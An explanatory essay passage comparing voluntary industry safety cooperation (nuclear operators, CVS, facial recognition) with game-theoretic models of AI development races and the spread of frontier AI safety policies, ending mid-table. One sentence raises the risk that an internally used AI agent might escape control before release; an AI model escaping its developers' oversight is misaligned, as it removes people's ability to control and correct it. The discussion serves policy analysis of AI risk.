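In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Shares in electric utilities fell across the country, and public opposition to nuclear power grew stronger. Nine months later, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Its founding chairman said that each operator had become "a hostage of each other licensee", because an accident at any plant would affect them all.

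*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) gives the most detailed account of how INPO works, and considers whether oil companies should copy it. INPO sends about 20 people to each site every two years, some of them permanent staff and the rest on loan from other operators. They spend two weeks at the plant, checking equipment and watching how people work, and INPO then grades the site from 1 (best) to 5.

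Once a year, the president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reads out every plant's grade, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), to the operators' chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant gets a 4 must explain it to the others on the spot, and a plant that gets a 5 must shut down. The public never learns the grades, so an operator cannot use a good one to win customers.

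The operators' mutual insurer may see the grades, though, and charges more to cover plants with low ones. An operator that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and probably would lose its coverage. INPO also tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, about serious problems at particular plants.

INPO used this power at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. Starting in 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and the regulator eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

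People in the industry give less credit to penalties. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives and to frank, private reviews. Peer pressure was probably the main day-to-day influence on plants, but Peach Bottom shut down only when a regulator ordered it to.

Safety was also profitable for nuclear operators. American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent by the late 2000s, so a typical reactor produced about 50 percent more electricity. Because regulation limited competition between utilities, an operator could also spend more on safety without losing customers to a cheaper rival.

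It is uncertain how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every operator joined, so there are no outsiders to compare them with, and the regulator tightened its own rules in the same years. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

Electric utilities did worse where no regulator backed their promises. They managed the toxic ash from coal-fired power stations under a voluntary plan, and the federal government chose not to regulate it. In 2008, an ash dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of ash slurry. The dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants that INPO inspected.

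### CVS stops selling cigarettes

CVS, one of the two largest American pharmacy chains, announced in February 2014 that it would stop selling tobacco, and removed it from its roughly 7,700 stores that September. It expected to lose about $2 billion a year in sales, including what smokers bought alongside tobacco. That was under 2 percent of its revenue, but losing those sales would lower its profit per share by about 4 percent.

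The company had a commercial reason to accept the loss. It was expanding its clinics and its business of managing drug benefits for employers and insurers, and cigarettes looked out of place in a healthcare company. Front-of-store sales fell over the next year, as it had expected, but total revenue kept growing because the rest of the business was much larger.

CVS's main rivals, Walgreens and Rite Aid, did not follow it in ending tobacco sales, even after more than two dozen state attorneys general urged large retailers to do so. Walgreens raised its minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in 2019, but by then federal officials had publicly criticized it for selling to minors. Massachusetts and New York later banned tobacco sales in pharmacies, so rivals that stopped selling tobacco there were complying with the law, not following CVS.

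CVS did have one way to put pressure on rivals. Its drug-benefit business offered employers a plan that could charge patients up to $15 more for a prescription from a pharmacy that sold tobacco. The extra charge would have driven away some of a rival's prescription customers, who are worth more to a pharmacy than smokers. But few employers took up the plan, so the threat remained small.

Jennifer Polinski and colleagues, most of whom worked for CVS, examined household purchase records and found that leakage to other shops, such as petrol stations, did not cancel the whole effect. Households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38 percent more likely to stop buying them than households that had bought them elsewhere. The estimate is imprecise, and a household that stops buying cigarettes has not necessarily stopped smoking. CVS estimated that total cigarette sales across all retailers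 fell by about 1 percent in states where it had a large market share.

### Three announcements in four days

On 8 June 2020, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. On 10 June, Amazon suspended police use of its system, Rekognition, for a year. On 11 June, Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law governed its use.

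IBM's withdrawal was the broadest, because it applied to all customers, but IBM had little business in the field. Amazon had the most visible police customers, although one of them, a sheriff's office in Oregon, paid only a few dollars a month. Microsoft said it had no police contracts to cancel, so it gave up only future sales.

The three companies were responding to the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer on 25 May and to the protests against police racism, which involved millions of Americans. Researchers had already shown that commercial systems, including IBM's and Microsoft's, made far more errors on the faces of darker-skinned women than on those of lighter-skinned men.

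Amazon's decision looks most like a rival matching IBM's move. Amazon had defended selling facial recognition to police for two years, against objections from civil rights groups and some of its own employees, then reversed its position two days after IBM's letter. But Amazon had also refused to change before the protests began, so its earlier refusal can't show whether IBM or the protests changed its mind. IBM's announcement may have affected the timing of Amazon's decision more than the decision itself.

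Specialist suppliers such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI kept selling to the police. Most of them sold to governments and had no consumer brand to protect, so the protests gave them little reason to stop. Clearview said its American police customers grew from about 2,400 agencies in 2020 to more than 3,100 in 2022. The company was already growing quickly, so the increase doesn't show how many customers it gained from the withdrawals.

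Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021. In 2023, however, IBM signed a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometric system for the British government that included face matching for the police. IBM said this was not general-purpose facial recognition and so did not break its promise.

### What four cases can support

| Case | Cost of the measure | Could customers see who complied? | Did one firm's failure hurt the others? | Who could punish a laggard? | Response |
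|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Each member largely decided | Hardly | Yes | The association, which expelled nobody | Members cut pollution no faster than others |
| Nuclear operators | High, partly repaid by more reliable plants | No | Yes, severely | Fellow operators, the insurer and the regulator | Every operator took part |
| CVS | Under 2 percent of revenue | Yes | Little | Almost nobody | The main rivals kept selling |
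| Facial recognition | Small | Yes, for well-known brands | Partly | Protesters and employees | Three large firms acted and specialists did not |

No first mover clearly lost customers other than those who wanted the product it had stopped selling. This is weak evidence that going first is commercially safe, because the nuclear operators' customers mostly could not switch suppliers and the other companies gave up little. Firms also choose when to go first, and they are most likely to do so where they would lose least.

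The comparison counts against the claims that a shared reputation or public visibility is enough to make companies act. The chemical companies had a common reputation to protect, but that alone did not make them reduce pollution faster. Walgreens kept selling cigarettes even though any customer could see that it did.

The case for sanctions is plausible but less secure. The nuclear industry had the strongest sanctions, but it also had few operators, little competition and a danger that could close every plant. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. The events at Peach Bottom are stronger evidence than the comparison between industries, because there the regulator and INPO forced a change on an operator that had resisted it.

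All four cases are also well known, and three of them involve large companies that could easily survive a mistake. If a small firm had adopted an expensive safety measure, lost its customers and closed, probably no one would have studied it.

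## Shared danger and a prize for speed: how AI development changes the incentives

Pharmacies and chemical makers compete mainly for this year's customers. AI companies also compete to be first to build systems far more capable than today's, which could give the winner a lasting lead. But such a system might cause a disaster that ruins every company, no matter which one built it. Each company therefore has a reason to hurry to win the lead, but also a reason to slow down because of this shared hazard.

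*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this contest. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI does no harm if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so each team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins.

Suppose that there are two teams, A is ahead by *d*, and both know it. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe win by the other team at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. If A chooses safety *s*, B can win by choosing just under *s* − *d*, which is worth about *s* − *d* to B. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). B therefore lets A win as long as

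*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), that is, when *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, A can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 40 percent. If A has no lead, it can maintain no safety at all.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows with the number of teams and with how much they know about one another. The teams choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can use that only to decide how many precautions to drop.

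Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled races that last many rounds. Unsafe development is *v* times as fast as safe development but carries a probability *p* of losing everything. In a short race for a large prize, two safe firms do better than two unsafe ones when *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But a safe firm wins nothing against an unsafe one, so a firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe should choose safety only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When *p* is between the two thresholds, both firms would gain from joint safety, but firms that imitate whoever is doing best end up unsafe.

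Han and colleagues then added firms that start out safe and copy their rival's previous move. This did not change the outcome of short races. In long races, where each round's income matters more than the final prize, safe firms and copiers did better than reckless ones. Copying can discourage recklessness only if enough of the race is left for the copier's response to hurt the reckless firm.

### When slowing down is worth it

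Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment. Firm 1, with capability *A*₁, earns profits at the rate

exp(*αA*₁ − *βA*₂),

where *α* is larger than *β*, so a firm gains more from its own progress than it loses from its rival's equal progress. Full speed is 1. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. Racing means developing at speed 1, and pacing means holding capability to the speed of safety.

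The danger may grow as capability pulls further ahead, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value to the firms as the changing danger does.

A firm that paces gives up 1 − *g* of progress per unit of time, which slows the growth of its profits by (1 − *g*)*α*. If its rival paces too, the firm gets back (1 − *g*)*β*, because the rival is taking less business from it. Pacing together therefore costs each firm (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), while pacing against a rival that races costs the full (1 − *g*)*α*. These two costs are the cutoffs:

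| Effective hazard | Result for two firms that start level, with safety abreast of them |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Both race |
| Between the cutoffs | Both race, or both pace |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Both pace |

Between the cutoffs, the firms are in an assurance game. Below the lower cutoff, even two firms that trusted each other completely would earn more by racing, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The public might still want them to pace, since the calculation includes only the firms' lost profits.

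In Fudenberg and Koh's example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *g* is 1/2, the discount rate *r* is 3 and the effective hazard is 0.9. The hazard lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so both outcomes are possible. If two level firms pace for ever, each gets 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 1/2.5, or 0.4 for each unit of its current profit rate. If they race for ever, each gets 1/2.9, or 0.3448.

Now suppose A is slightly ahead, by 0.1, and B will race whatever happens. If A paces until B catches up and then races, A gets 0.3396. If A races from the start, it gets 0.3448, so it has no reason to slow down.

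The comparison changes if B is willing to pace once it has caught up, because A's slowdown is then worth about 0.370. If A can immediately see what B does after catching up, A should slow down whenever it thinks B is more than about 17 percent likely to pace. Slowing down risks about 1.5 percent of A's value for a possible gain of 7 percent.

When A slows down, even a cooperative B keeps racing until it catches up, and only then matches A's pace. Until then, A cannot tell from B's speed whether B is cooperating or exploiting A's restraint.

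A larger lead makes A less willing to slow down, because it has more to give up before B catches up. In the example, if the lead is more than about 0.29, A would rather race forever than slow down immediately, even if it were certain that B would pace after catching up.

Fudenberg and Koh don't specify how long their unit of time is. If firms discount the future at 30 percent a year, one unit is ten years, A's lead of 0.1 is a year's work at full speed, and the effective hazard is 9 percent a year. The example shows how the incentives work and does not forecast what any company would do.

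Faster progress in safety, greater patience and greater danger all favour pacing. But when capability is already far ahead of safety, the firms keep racing because safety would take too long to catch up. The model assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms spend on it, which excludes free-riding on another firm's safety research. It also assumes that both firms know how large the danger is.

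### Does a greater danger make firms more careful?

By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) found that in a race where the first to deploy takes nearly everything, a catastrophe shared by all players does not deter any of them, however bad it would be.

Suppose the chance of ruin is 20 percent whichever firm deploys first. If A deploys, it has an 80 percent chance of winning the prize and a 20 percent chance of ruin. If A waits, B deploys, and A faces the same 20 percent chance of ruin without the prize. Because the risk is the same either way, the severity of ruin doesn't affect A's choice. If waiting lowered the chance of ruin to 10 percent, A would wait if ruin were bad enough.

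The disagreement is therefore about whether one firm's restraint makes the disaster less likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's restraint reduces the danger, because the danger depends on the most advanced capability anywhere. But if two firms are level, one firm slowing down achieves nothing unless the other responds. Tan's result applies best to the last moments of a race, when a rival is about to deploy anyway. Tan proposes changing the incentives by making the deploying firm liable for the harm or by sharing the prize.

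### What a rival cannot see

Fudenberg and Koh first assume that firms observe each other's capability immediately. In an extension, a new AI model becomes visible, and begins to earn money and create danger, only after a lag *L*. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. The rival races in response, but the cheating firm keeps its lead.

The longest lag at which pacing holds depends on the hazard. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever capability is above the safety level, with the other numbers unchanged. Cheating then yields more than the 0.4 from pacing once the lag exceeds 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, that limit falls to 0.09. If a unit of time is ten years, the limits are about six years at the higher hazard and ten and a half months at the lower. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. Pacing holds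 at any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, because each firm would rather pace even if its rival raced.

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. Such an evaluator could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases the danger, because the teams in their model could not respond to anything they learned after choosing.

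### Three companies that are level

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies a race between three companies, none of which starts ahead. All three begin with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout. A company that reaches this goal earlier has a better chance of winning a prize worth half the industry's final value, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys the value of all of them.

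Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. Arriving a month later costs a company 0.25 percent of its value through discounting and 2.5 percent through worse odds of winning the prize, or 2.75 percent in all. But when one company delays, only its own third of the industry's danger falls. It therefore accepts the month only if the same delay by all three would reduce cumulative hazard (the monthly rates of catastrophe added up) by three times 2.75, or 8.25 percentage points. Gan calls this the racing hurdle and divides it into three parts:

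| Part of the hurdle | Percentage points a month |
|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 |
| Ignoring the danger to the other companies | 0.50 |
| Competing for the prize | 7.50 |
| Total | 8.25 |

Under a common rule that binds all three companies, the hurdle is only 0.25, because they take the whole danger into account and one of them wins the prize anyway. In Gan's scenario, racing companies spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The best common rule cuts that share to 0.06 percent, extends the time to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. If the rule can add no more than 12 months, the chance is 47 percent.

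If only one company adopts the 0.06 percent share, its rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 points to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of the one the common rule achieves. Most of it comes from the careful company itself. The chance would have fallen to about 61 percent even if its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, so their response contributes only about 4 points.

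Rivals can also speed up. When A slows, B's chance of winning the prize rises, so B has more to lose from a catastrophe, which favours caution. But B also has more reason to hurry, because its odds move closer to even, where a small gain in speed changes them most. The balance depends on *k*, the value of the prize divided by what each company gets just by surviving. When one of *N* companies that start level slows slightly, Gan finds that the others slow down if *k* is above *N*(*N* − 2) and speed up if it is below. The threshold is 0 for two companies, 3 for three and 8 for four. Gan's scenario has three companies and sets *k* at 3, so rivals don't respond to a very small slowdown by one of them.

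These responses are best replies, not attempts to sustain a rival's restraint by copying it. The companies in Gan's model fix their research shares once, so none can promise to stay slow only while the others do. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, which follows if nobody can respond to a broken pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, and between the cutoffs the prospect of a race is enough to keep both pacing.

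The numbers are inputs to a scenario, not estimates of the danger or of any company's position. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the 50 percent research share, then set the importance of arriving early so that racing companies would choose that share. The 7.5 points for the prize are therefore the amount needed to produce an assumed level of racing. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the total hurdle falls to about 1.7. Gan also leaves out the income that companies earn along the way and holds their safety spending fixed.

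### A leader with time to spare

One developer's restraint works much better in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about two countries. The leading country is six months ahead, and if both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader alone pauses capability research for 12 months and moves that computing power into safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent. A mutual pause of the same length lowers it to 27 percent, so the follower's participation reduces the risk by only 2 more percentage points.

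The leader can pause for so long because the follower gets about four fifths of its initial progress from the leader's methods. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. Most of the danger comes late in development, so the follower adds little of it during that year. By the time the leader restarts, its growing stock of chips has doubled its research capacity. What it has learned from a year of greatly expanded safety research alone cuts the danger from a model of any given capability by almost 90 percent.

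In the three-company race, the rivals are level from the start, so when one company slows down, the others keep producing two thirds of the danger. The size of the lead thus explains much of the difference between Gan's results. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

The rest of the difference comes from Gan's assumption that all danger ends when the first country finishes, perhaps because it can use its AI to protect everyone. If the follower also finishes, with its weaker safety, the chance of catastrophe is 94 percent when the leader pauses for 12 months and 99 percent when both race. A lead is therefore much less useful if the leader cannot also make its rival's system safe. Gan also fixes the follower's research programme in advance, so the model cannot show whether the leader's example would change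 it.

The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. Gan tested a limit on the monthly danger from the leader's own systems, which takes effect mostly late in development. The limit lowers the danger from those systems alone, but raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because the follower catches up while both have highly capable systems.

A mutual pause also becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts, because growing computing power reduces the time a country that secretly resumes research needs to catch up. The follower needs 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, although the visible gap has not changed.

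Inspectors don't have to be certain of catching a cheat. In Gan's illustration, a country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1 if its rival finds out in time and starts racing. With a probability *q* of timely discovery, cheating does not pay when

*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*) ≤ 2.5, that is, when *q* is at least about 32 percent.

As the time available shrinks, inspectors must work harder to keep *q* at that level. After about 19 months in the illustration, inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. Gan chose these payoffs and costs too, so the 19-month figure is not a prediction of how long a treaty would last.

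### How long are the leads?

AI companies look more like Gan's three evenly matched companies than like the two countries. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar results four months later. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within days of each other that their systems had earned gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The leading companies have remained close in capability since then.

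Even the six-month lead in Gan's two-country paper is based on a judgment by the AI Futures Project, which put the gap at four to eight months. A company that leads by two months cannot expect to stay ahead if it pauses for a year.

Gan's prize formula suggests how much a delay might reduce a company's chance of winning. If three companies are level, each has a 33 percent chance. If one arrives six months after the other two, its chance falls to 24 percent, and if it arrives a year after them, to 17 percent. A company that valued only the prize would consider this a large loss. One that also valued its existing business, or feared a disaster more, might accept the shorter delay.

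Short leads can also help cooperation in some ways. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader with a close rival finds out sooner whether that rival will pace, and gives up less in the meantime. But this helps only if the leader can see when the rival has stopped racing.

### Does AI make waiting more expensive?

An AI company uses its own models to build better ones, so a company that stops improving its models also stops improving its research tools. In Gan's scenario, research with the same computing power is ten times as fast at the end of the 18 months as at the start. The companies make half their progress in the first 15 months and the other half in the last 3. A three-month delay near the end can therefore leave a company behind by half the total progress.

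Growing computing power has the opposite effect. In Gan's scenario, a company that cuts its research share from 50 to 25 percent reaches the end only about four months later, after 22 months instead of 18, because it does more of the work with a larger stock of chips.

It is uncertain how much AI already speeds up research. Companies say that their models write much of their code, but these are the companies' own counts, and writing code is only one part of research. In a randomised trial with tools from early 2025, the nonprofit evaluator METR found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is weak evidence of present speeds, but it is still a reason to be wary of developers' own estimates.

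How much a company loses by waiting also depends on what it stops doing. If it delays a release but uses the new model internally, it loses sales while its research continues to accelerate. If it stops training the model or keeps its researchers from using it, it loses research speed as well. Rivals have less reason to match a delayed release if they suspect the company is using the time to pull ahead.

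### What companies hold back

Rivals often cannot tell which of these a company is doing. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of safety work. When it announced its Olympiad result in 2025, it said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Careful testing before release thus lengthens the lag that makes pacing harder to sustain. A company can avoid this conflict by letting outsiders examine a model during testing.

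Outsiders have begun to get such access. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites a METR report from May 2026, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model creates no danger until the company deploys it, but an agent used internally might escape control before then. A lag in disclosure would then hide some of the danger as well as the cheating.

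Watching a company from outside is a poor substitute for keeping evaluators inside it. A large data centre is hard to hide, but its size does not show whether the company is using it to train a new model, test an old one or serve customers. Evaluators inside the company could find out, but rivals can respond in time only if the evaluators are free to tell them, or at least to confirm that the company is keeping its promise.

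### Who benefits from the safety research?

Restraint does more good if the rival can use what the first mover learns. In Gan's two-country scenario, the leader pauses for 12 months. If both countries later finish, the chance of catastrophe is 94 percent, but it falls to 47 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. The leader could therefore do more good by publishing its safety findings than by persuading the follower to join the same short pause.

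But competitors may use added safety to go faster. In Gan's three-company scenario, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the companies did not change their speed. Instead, they raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance falls only to 66 percent. This offsetting by speed cancels about a quarter of the improvement. Gan finds a similar reaction when all three companies must spend more on safety. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which calls for audits but sets no limit on speed, to lower the danger without slowing the race.

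In the same model, by contrast, if every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI systems more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Gan describes this as an ideal case. A company that publishes late keeps a head start, and one that withholds its best results still has a reason to race. Foreign rivals could also read the published findings.

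AI companies have used one another's safety research before. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training AI systems on human judgments of their behaviour. The researchers saw it as a step towards systems that do what people want, and companies across the industry adopted versions of it. The method also made chatbots much more useful to customers, so it probably sped up the race.

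## Did AI companies copy each other's safety policies?

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first policy tying an AI company's safeguards to what its models could do. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter protections, and it would pause if it could not. By December 2025, eleven other companies had published policies of the same general kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares all twelve, including these five:

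| Company | First published | Dangers covered in December 2025 | Conditions for stopping development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Yes |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | The same weapons as Anthropic; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; AI with harmful goals of its own | Yes |
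| Meta | February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | Yes |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Malicious use; loss of control | No, only for stopping a release |

### Rivals, advisers and governments

A later policy counts as matching a rival's only if it was costly and the company would not have adopted it anyway. Anthropic (2026) claims that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones "within a few months". OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies came three and eight months after Anthropic's, respectively. That order is consistent with the claim, but both companies had other reasons to write a policy.

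METR says it introduced the idea in 2023, before any company had tried it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) credits other organisations with publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies", which is Anthropic's name for its policy, but the link leads to a page by METR's predecessor. OpenAI also cites voluntary safety commitments it had made that July at the White House's request. In October, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park, and OpenAI announced the team that would write its framework. Anthropic's example may well have affected the form and timing of OpenAI's policy, but OpenAI would probably have published something without it.

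Governments had a clearer influence on the later adopters. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Only three of them already had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Google DeepMind had published its own days before the Seoul summit. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the month of the Paris summit. The deadline explains this timing much better than Anthropic's example from seventeen months earlier.

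Companies faced no penalty for missing the deadline. Four more companies joined the commitments later, bringing the total to twenty, but only twelve had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Zhipu and Minimax. IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind.

Some of these promises have since become legal duties. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and signatories to the European Union's code of practice are expected to supply one to regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit these rules. Policies that companies publish because of these rules do not count as matches.

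California can also fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine makes a clear promise more credible, but it gives companies a reason to promise less.

### What spread and what did not

The best evidence of direct borrowing is in the footnotes of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), where OpenAI writes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework helped shape OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track. The policies also describe some dangers in similar ways. Anthropic worries about a model that could help people with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, OpenAI about one that could help anyone with basic technical training, and the Emirati company G42 about one that could help someone with introductory biology. Microsoft grades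 risks as low, medium, high or critical, the same four levels that OpenAI used in 2023.

Shared advisers could explain some of these similarities, and the companies did not copy everything. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its safety framework. A later version of Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation.

According to METR's comparison, all twelve policies describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine give conditions for halting a release and eight give conditions for halting development, so the promise to stop spread almost as widely as the thresholds. But that promise requires nothing of a company until a model becomes dangerous enough to trigger it. METR also checked only whether each policy included these elements, not how firmly they bound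 the company.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the wording and scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final say.

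A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent. Even Anthropic could have gained 20 points by copying its rivals. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices combined would score 75 percent and the median company scored 20. Seven companies scored zero on internal audits, and most scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk. Such an executive costs far less than a six-month delay, so expense alone does not explain what companies left out. They may also have avoided measures that would let someone overrule their leaders.

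These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it has written. The criteria come from a scheme that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped develop. Other assessors might weight them differently, but the wording would still be vague.

Companies also kept control over outside checks. OpenAI promises independent testing of a model's capabilities only if it decides the model needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic's 2026 policy requires outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions, which its models had not yet met when it published the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust that helps oversee the company the power to request such a review (Anthropic, 2026).

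The best candidate for a company matching a rival's costly safety measure concerns biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections, including software that blocks dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic says some other companies have since introduced similar filters, which cost money and can annoy legitimate users, so adopting them takes more than rewording a policy. But OpenAI might have built its filters on the same schedule without Anthropic, because its own framework, published a month before Anthropic activated its protections, already required safeguards against misuse before the release of any model with high biological capability.

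### When a rival is less careful

Some policies, including OpenAI's 2025 framework, let a company relax its safeguards if a rival lacks them. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm what the rival had done, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the rival's.

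Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause in OpenAI's policy, but Anthropic had included a similar one earlier. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic extended it to cases where a rival had passed, or would soon pass, one of its capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic could then act on a forecast, while OpenAI must confirm that the rival has already developed or released such a system. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind also warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

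If two companies followed OpenAI's conditions and could see each other's safeguards perfectly, they could not keep driving each other's safeguards lower, because each would have to stay above the other. At worst, both would lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer. But companies can't see most of a rival's safeguards. Suppose two companies both start with safeguards worth 100 points, and each underrates the other's by 10 percent. The first believes its rival is at 90 and cuts its own to 91. The second sees that 91 as about 82 and cuts to 83. After three cuts each, they are at 63 and 58, although each believed at every cut that it was still more careful than the other. OpenAI's duty to confirm the facts and share information makes such a decline less likely, but only if rivals disclose enough for it to check.

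The condition about overall risk can also fail when several companies apply it separately. Suppose one reckless company creates a 10 percent chance of severe harm in a year, and each of four careful companies would add half a percentage point by relaxing its safeguards. Each might call its own half point negligible beside the existing 10, but together they would add 2 points.

A policy can have a similar effect without mentioning relaxed safeguards. Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival has already released a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model may no longer count as uniquely enabling it. OpenAI avoids this problem in its biological threshold by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release cannot raise the baseline.

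### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy, and it no longer promises to pause whenever it cannot keep risks acceptably low. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They include security strong enough to stop hackers working for a government from stealing a model, which Anthropic had previously promised to reach on its own.

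Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

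Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and the strictest security might be impossible without their help. Williams and Freund add that under the old policy, declaring a model dangerous could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to do so.

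The new policy still contains conditional promises, which depend on how Anthropic stands in relation to its rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
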